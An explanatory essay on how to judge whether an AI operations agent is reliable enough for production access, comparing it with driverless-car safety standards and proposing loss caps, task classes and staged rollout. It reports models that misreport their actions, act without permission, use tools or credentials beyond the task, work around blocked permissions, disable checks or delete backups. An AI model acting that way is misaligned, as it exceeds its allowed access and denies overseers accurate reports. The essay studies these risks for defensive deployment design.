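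The case for deploying an agent once it matches human reliability is strongest where failures do little harm and are easy to reverse. Parity may even be too strict for such tasks, since the benefits of a slightly less reliable agent could far outweigh the harm from its extra failures. Koopman and Widen cite a similar argument about driving from a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which argued for allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than people, because more people would die while waiting for near-perfect cars. A more extreme version would accept extra deaths now to speed up the development of safer cars. Koopman and Widen object that this makes today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones. A company that lets a weak agent learn on live customer databases similarly puts its current customers at risk for the benefit of future ones.

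### The careful and competent driver

British law compares driverless cars with good drivers instead of average ones. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (*Statement of safety principles*, 2024). *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a government research page, explains that the law already judged human drivers by this standard.

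The Act's second aim is that British roads should be safer with these cars than without them. This partly deals with the problem of added activity. If cheap driverless taxis doubled traffic, the total number of crashes could rise even if every car met the first aim.

The draft principles in the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) would have automated vehicles match careful and competent human drivers rather than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay the cars and their safety benefits. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*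 (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

The draft has no numerical target, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions. The department expects British trials to be too small to test one for some years, and collision figures are available only after a car has been approved. The draft instead proposes ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving only within the limits the car was designed for. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an even more concrete benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

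A company could describe a careful operator in the same way. She confirms which server she is on, tests that a backup restores before deleting anything, asks when a ticket is ambiguous, and does only what the ticket covers. Testers can check for these habits in a few dozen scenarios, whereas measuring the rate of rare disasters takes thousands of changes. For example, they would quickly fail an agent that almost never asks what "the old one" in a ticket refers to.

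The weakness of the department's approach is its assumption that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. An AI agent can behave carefully, for example by printing the server's name before every command, and still choose the wrong server. Careful behaviour is therefore a sensible requirement for deployment, but the company still has to count failures afterwards.

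### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people want much more than parity. I-Connect007's *Self-driving Cars Must Reduce Traffic Fatalities by at least 75%* describes a study in the journal *Risk Analysis* that asked people what risk they would accept from driverless cars. They wanted the cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and co-authors in which people considered that range only tolerable, and would broadly accept cars that were about a hundred times safer.

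Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. That would satisfy the lower demand, but the surveys were mainly about deaths, and Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to compare death rates.

British opinion looks less demanding. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents to its consultation supported it and 39% opposed it, though some opponents doubted the cars could meet it. In six workshops for the Department for Transport, people were more willing to accept the standard once they understood it was higher than the average driver's.

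These surveys are weak evidence of what people would tolerate in practice, because respondents give up nothing by answering "five times safer". They are even weaker evidence about database administration, where the views of a company's customers matter more than those of the general public. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that customers who have forgiven its engineers' mistakes will forgive the same number from an agent.

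### Five possible standards

The agent from the earlier example makes 100,000 changes a year and fails on 4% of them, with serious failures on 0.04%. The staff make 20,000 changes a year and fail on 5%, with serious failures on 0.05%. The agent therefore has a lower rate of serious failures but causes more of them, 40 a year compared with 10. Whether it should get access depends on the standard used.

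| Standard | Requirement for the company | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parity on average harm | Failures cost no more than $600 per change | Passes, at about $480 |
| Parity plus a cap | Also, no single event can cost over $5 million | Fails if it can delete many databases at once |
| Fixed target of 99.9% | At most 0.1% of changes fail | Fails, as do the staff |
| Five times safer than people | At most 1% fail, and 0.01% seriously | Fails |
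| Whole-team comparison | The team does no more harm with the agent than without it | Unknown until the company measures it |

*The $5 million cap is an assumption.*

**A cap on the worst credible loss** guards against losses that averages and trials miss. If each serious failure costs $1 million, the company can enforce a $5 million cap by letting the agent change only five databases before an independent check. A shared flaw could then destroy at most five databases. Deciding which losses are credible is difficult. PocketOS's founder, for example, would probably have ruled out losing his production data, because he didn't know what his token permitted. It is safer to assume the worst damage that the agent's credentials permit and the company can't reverse.

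Many companies limit what human administrators can do, for instance by requiring two engineers to approve a dangerous command, so a cap on an agent with the same credentials isn't necessarily unfair. Where a cap is easy to add, the company should apply it to its staff as well, because it also limits what a disgruntled employee can destroy.

A fixed target, such as Rabanser and colleagues' 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, doesn't depend on how well human operators perform. The researchers wrote in March 2026 that no agent came close, and operations tests published since then haven't changed that. The researchers also cite industrial safety standards that tie the permitted failure rate to the consequences of a failure. Aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

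If the company applies a 99.9% target to every kind of failure, it rejects an agent that fails 4% of the time and keeps staff who fail 5% of the time. The target makes more sense for serious failures alone. The staff avoid these 99.95% of the time and the agent 99.96%, so both would meet the lower end of the range. The upper end would allow the agent one serious failure a year, but to show that the agent meets it, the company would need about 300,000 changes without a serious failure, or three years of the agent's work.

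Requiring **a multiple of human safety** leaves room for error in the human baseline. Koopman and Widen note that a very large margin would let evaluators ignore many small differences between the two groups, but would demand more safety than parity requires. *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times* (2023), a post on Koopman's blog, is stricter still and suggests that designers aim for cars 100 times safer than people. One factor of ten allows for engineering problems, and the other for public expectations and the chance of an unlucky early crash.

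For the company in the example, a factor of five can be justified without appealing to public opinion, because it cancels out the fivefold increase in changes. A company whose agent only took over existing work would not have this justification.

**A comparison of whole teams** comes closest to what the company needs to know. It includes both engineers who catch the agent's mistakes and reviewers who can't keep up with it. But the company has to give both teams the same safeguards. Koopman and Widen call the problem with unequal safeguards a "risk subsidy". In their example, driverless cars have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, but all of the improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, and the computer driver makes things worse. As some real evidence of this, they cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users of one automation feature had an 11% higher crash rate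 with it on than with it off.

Suppose the company introduces the agent and better backups in the same month, and serious failures fall from ten a year to seven. If the backups alone would have cut them to four, the agent causes three extra serious failures a year, even though it appears to prevent three. The right comparison is between a team that has both the agent and the new backups and a team that has only the new backups.

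The whole-team comparison is therefore the best guide to whether the company should use the agent at all. It is too slow and too coarse for deciding on each kind of task. A year without a disaster is also weak evidence of how large the worst loss could be, so the company needs a cap on that loss as well. Parity works best as a test for approving tasks whose failures are small and reversible.

### How developers and deployers decide now

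Developers mostly compare a new model with their previous one. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

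Both faults would be serious in an operator, because the second is overreach and the first makes overreach harder to find. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Operators need some persistence, since agents in the Incident-Arena test often failed by stopping too early. But a persistent agent is also more likely to look for a way around a blocked permission.

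OpenAI had used the same kind of comparison to support an earlier release. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but without a figure for engineers on the same tasks, it doesn't show how either model compares with people. Developers compare models with each other because they can run the same tests on both cheaply, and because their customers' staff vary too much to provide a single human baseline. A company that wants to know whether a model matches its own staff therefore has to test this itself.

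OpenAI also varies its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse once customers have them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, after an incident in July showed that isolation alone could not contain its models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before certain kinds of training continue. The company's long-term aim is for this documentation to amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power.

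Plumb's survey suggests that companies using agents decide where to use them mainly by how risky the task is, as the Australian guidance recommends. This is sensible, but a company needs to define "low-risk" and know what evidence would justify moving an agent to riskier work.

### Sorting tasks and setting a test for each class

The company with 40 operators can sort its tasks by how easily it can undo a failure and how much damage the worst failure could do.

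| Class | Examples | Test before the agent works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: quick to undo, worst loss under $10,000 | Restarting one of eight identical web servers | No more failures or overreach than the staff |
| Moderate: slow to undo or easy to miss, worst loss up to $5 million | Firewall rules, ordinary access rights, new database columns | No more failures or overreach than careful staff, plus a working limit on the total loss |
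| Severe: impossible to undo, or worst loss over $5 million | Deleting data, changing backups, granting administrator rights | None, so a person carries out the step |

The worst possible loss depends on what the agent's key permits as well as on the task it is assigned. Restarting a web server is a minor task if the key permits only restarts, but a severe one if it can also delete storage volumes. The company can often move a task to a lower class by narrowing the key's permissions or adding a delay, as Railway did for deletions.

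The company can decide which permissions to remove by using a method from *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026). The tester looks at the agent's wrong answers in a realistic test, lists the permissions each would have needed to cause harm, and withholds those that the right answer doesn't need. In the paper's example, an agent has to summarise secret briefing notes in which some lines lack a classification. The agent should suggest classifications for a person to review and leave those lines out of the summary. It therefore doesn't need permission to edit the notes or summarise those lines, and without those permissions it can't leak them.

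For example, the company might find in tests that an agent asked to free up disk space sometimes deletes old backups, when the correct solution only compresses logs. The company can then remove the agent's access to backups. This method finds only the errors that come up in the test, and it doesn't help when the right and wrong actions need the same permission.

### Widening access in stages

For each minor or moderate class, the company can widen the agent's access in four stages:

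1. The agent works on an isolated copy of the systems, where the company tests it against the staff.
2. It proposes changes to the live systems, and an engineer approves and runs them.
3. It makes changes alone on a tenth of the systems, starting with the least important.
4. It makes changes alone on all systems in that class.

In the second stage, the company should record what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it. This record shows how often the agent errs on its own, while the reviewer still prevents the harm. The third stage has to start small because a good record with human approval doesn't prove that the agent is safe without that approval. Passing one class of tasks shouldn't give the agent access to the next, since an agent that restarts servers perfectly may be bad at configuring firewalls.

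The company also has to decide in advance what will make it withdraw access. Apollo Research recommends that the US government define which behaviours disqualify an AI model from sensitive access, as it does for staff with security clearances, and respond to them by revoking access and holding a formal review. The company should stop every copy of the agent if any copy uses a credential from outside the task, turns off a check or misreports an action, even once. This is harsher than its treatment of staff, but copies of the agent probably share the same tendency.

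After a serious failure, the company should return the agent to the second stage until it has found the cause. It should also do this if a safeguard that the approval relied on fails, for example if a practice restore doesn't work or the logs have a gap, or if it no longer has enough engineers to take over from the agent.

Ordinary failures need a numerical limit, or managers will argue about each one. Suppose the agent makes 4,000 restarts a year and fails on 2% of them, or about 1.5 failures a week. If the company suspends the agent after six or more failures in a week, it will do so about once every four years even if the agent's reliability hasn't changed. If the failure rate jumps to 10%, the company has a 78% chance of suspending the agent in the first week.

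### A task that passes on parity and one that should not

Parity with human staff can be enough to justify letting an agent restart web servers. Suppose the staff do 4,000 restarts a year, each taking ten minutes, and 2% fail at a cost of $200 per failure. The servers hold no customer data, the other seven can carry the traffic while one restarts, and the agent's key allows only one restart at a time. If the parity test has a margin of 1 percentage point, an agent exactly as reliable as the staff has an 80% chance of passing with about 3,100 restarts each by the agent and the staff.

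If the agent were worse than the staff by the full margin, the company would have 40 more failed restarts a year, costing $8,000, but its engineers would save about 670 hours. A flaw shared by every copy of the agent could take down only one server before the key blocked the next restart. Because the company would lose little if the test result were wrong, it doesn't need a stricter standard.

Matching human reliability should not be enough to let the agent delete the old name column at the end of the database migration. Suppose the staff make 200 such deletions a year and permanently lose data once in every 1,000, or once every five years. Showing that the agent is no worse would take about 3,000 deletions without a permanent loss, which is 15 years of work. Even if the company knew that the rates were equal, the agent could delete the column from 50 customers' databases in an afternoon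 because of one misunderstanding about the backups. At $1 million each, the loss would be $50 million, ten times the cap.

The company can still give the agent most of the job. The agent renames the column instead of deleting it, so that any program still using it fails visibly and the agent can undo the change in seconds. After 30 days, a separate program compares the old names with the new ones and confirms that a backup outside the agent's reach can be restored. An engineer then deletes the column from five databases at a time, with a check after each batch. If the server enforces the batches and the checks, the worst loss falls to $5 million whoever issues the command. The deletion then becomes a moderate task, and the company can begin testing the agent on it.
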